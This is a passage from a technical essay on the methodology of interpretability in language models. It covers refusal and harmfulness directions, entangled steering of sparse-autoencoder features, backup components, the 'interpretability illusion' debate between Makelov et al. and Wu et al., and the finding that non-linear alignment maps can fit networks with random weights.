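On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other models and wordings gave similar results.

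This is good evidence that the two directions differ. It also rules out the simple explanation that the harmfulness direction pushes the model towards positive or negative words, because that direction made the model refuse in one task and say "Certainly" in the other. The harmfulness direction affects both outcomes and the refusal direction affects only one, as we would expect if the model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful.

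The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is a typical word of refusal. The direction could slightly increase perceived harm while pushing the model much harder towards "No", which would hide the increase. Neutral answer codes, such as the X and Y that Lu used, would remove this problem.

### Separate probes, entangled steering

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests whether concepts that probes can read separately can also be changed separately, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The study's probes scored at chance on unrelated concepts, and most features of its sparse autoencoders likewise responded to only one concept. The study then steered the feature most correlated with each value, such as "positive" or "science", and used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effects on all the values.

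The study scores each feature by dividing its effect on the value it is meant to change by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. Average scores for different autoencoders and models ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. Each sum covered seven to nine values, so a typical unintended effect was roughly 15 to 50% as large as the intended one. Some features scored much higher, above 1.

The study also steered two features at once, and the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two features can have perfectly additive effects even if each one changes both sentiment and subject area, so a researcher has to measure the unintended effects directly to show that the two directions are separate.

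These results don't necessarily apply to probe directions. The study steered sparse autoencoder features and used probes only to measure the effects, and it found that each concept was usually spread over about ten features. It set each feature to five times its highest value on the training data. At that strength, some unintended effects may come from pushing the model outside its normal range rather than from overlapping concepts. Since the outcomes were probe readings, we can't tell how much the generated text would have changed.

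### When a real cause shows no effect

Ablating a direction may have no effect even if the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks contain backup components, which are inactive until an ablation disables the usual ones. The model may also represent the concept at other tokens or layers that the intervention didn't reach.

If ablating the truth direction changes nothing, the researcher should check whether a validation probe can still detect truth in later layers. If it can, the model may have recovered the information from elsewhere, and the next step is to ablate the direction at several layers and tokens together. Researchers should also try more than one layer, since Gilg and colleagues' preference vector had a small effect on the model's choices at layer 31 but a very large one at layer 23.

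### When an effect is misleading

Steering with a large α can produce an activation unlike any that a real input produces, and the model's response then reveals little about how it normally works. A basic check is to compare v·h after steering with its range on ordinary text. Interchange keeps v·h within that range because it takes the value from a real input. However, it combines this value with the rest of another input's activation, and that combination may never occur in normal use.

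Makelov and colleagues show how such combinations can mislead. For example, a network might have activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third entries. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output is always x and comes entirely from the third entry.

Now take the input x = 1 and replace its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from x = 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction represented x. But the intervention produced this output by using variation in the first entry to make the second entry nonzero. Ablating the direction doesn't expose the problem, because it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output falls to zero, which is also what we would expect if the direction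 represented x.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it should be common in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Many directions in an MLP layer's hidden activations have no effect on its output and can play the role of the first entry. They used DAS on GPT-2 in a task where the model has to work out who received something from whom, and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the main activation passed between layers, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the model's components. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

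Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that can't affect the output and checking whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third entry of the example, which everyone agrees is a good direction. The output changes from 1 to 5 with the full direction but only to 1.8 with the remaining part, so the good direction fails. The supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 by the same calculation, so this version of the test doesn't distinguish the two. They also note that the MLP directions in GPT-2 had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, on a task that the model solves 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and say that their own studies often reach higher values, such as 85%.

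The example still matters for choosing between rivals, although Wu and colleagues are right about the test and about the weakness of the evidence from GPT-2. An entry that is always zero can't explain why the network's outputs normally differ, even if changing that entry in an intervention changes the output. The risk of mistaking such an effect for an explanation is greatest when researchers train a direction to change the output, as in DAS, because the training rewards any direction that has the intended effect. A difference of means between the two classes can't include a dormant direction, since by definition both classes have the same average along it. In the example, the difference of means points along (1, 0, 1), and an interchange along that direction produces (5, 0, 5), a normal activation. A logistic regression direction can include a dormant direction, because it can give weight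 to entries that only cancel noise. If intervening on a learned direction has the intended effect and intervening on the difference of means doesn't, the researcher should look for a dormant pathway before claiming to have found the concept.

DAS looks for a linear subspace. A more flexible method is to train a non-linear network to translate activations into the variables of a causal hypothesis and back. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps of this kind can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, such maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

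Suppose every input produces a different activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then act as a lookup table. We can label one of its outputs "truth" and build the map so that changing this output leads to an activation that produces the answer the hypothesis predicts. Another map could do the same for obedience, so both hypotheses would get perfect scores. The maps have learned the task, much as a powerful probe can memorise random labels.

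Linear subspaces limit this freedom but don't eliminate it. If k equals the number of entries in the activation, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, and the method replaces the whole activation, which transfers truth and obedience together. To support one rival, an experiment therefore needs a small subspace, a score on held-out inputs, a much lower score when the same procedure is run on a network with random weights, and little effect on the other rival's outcome.
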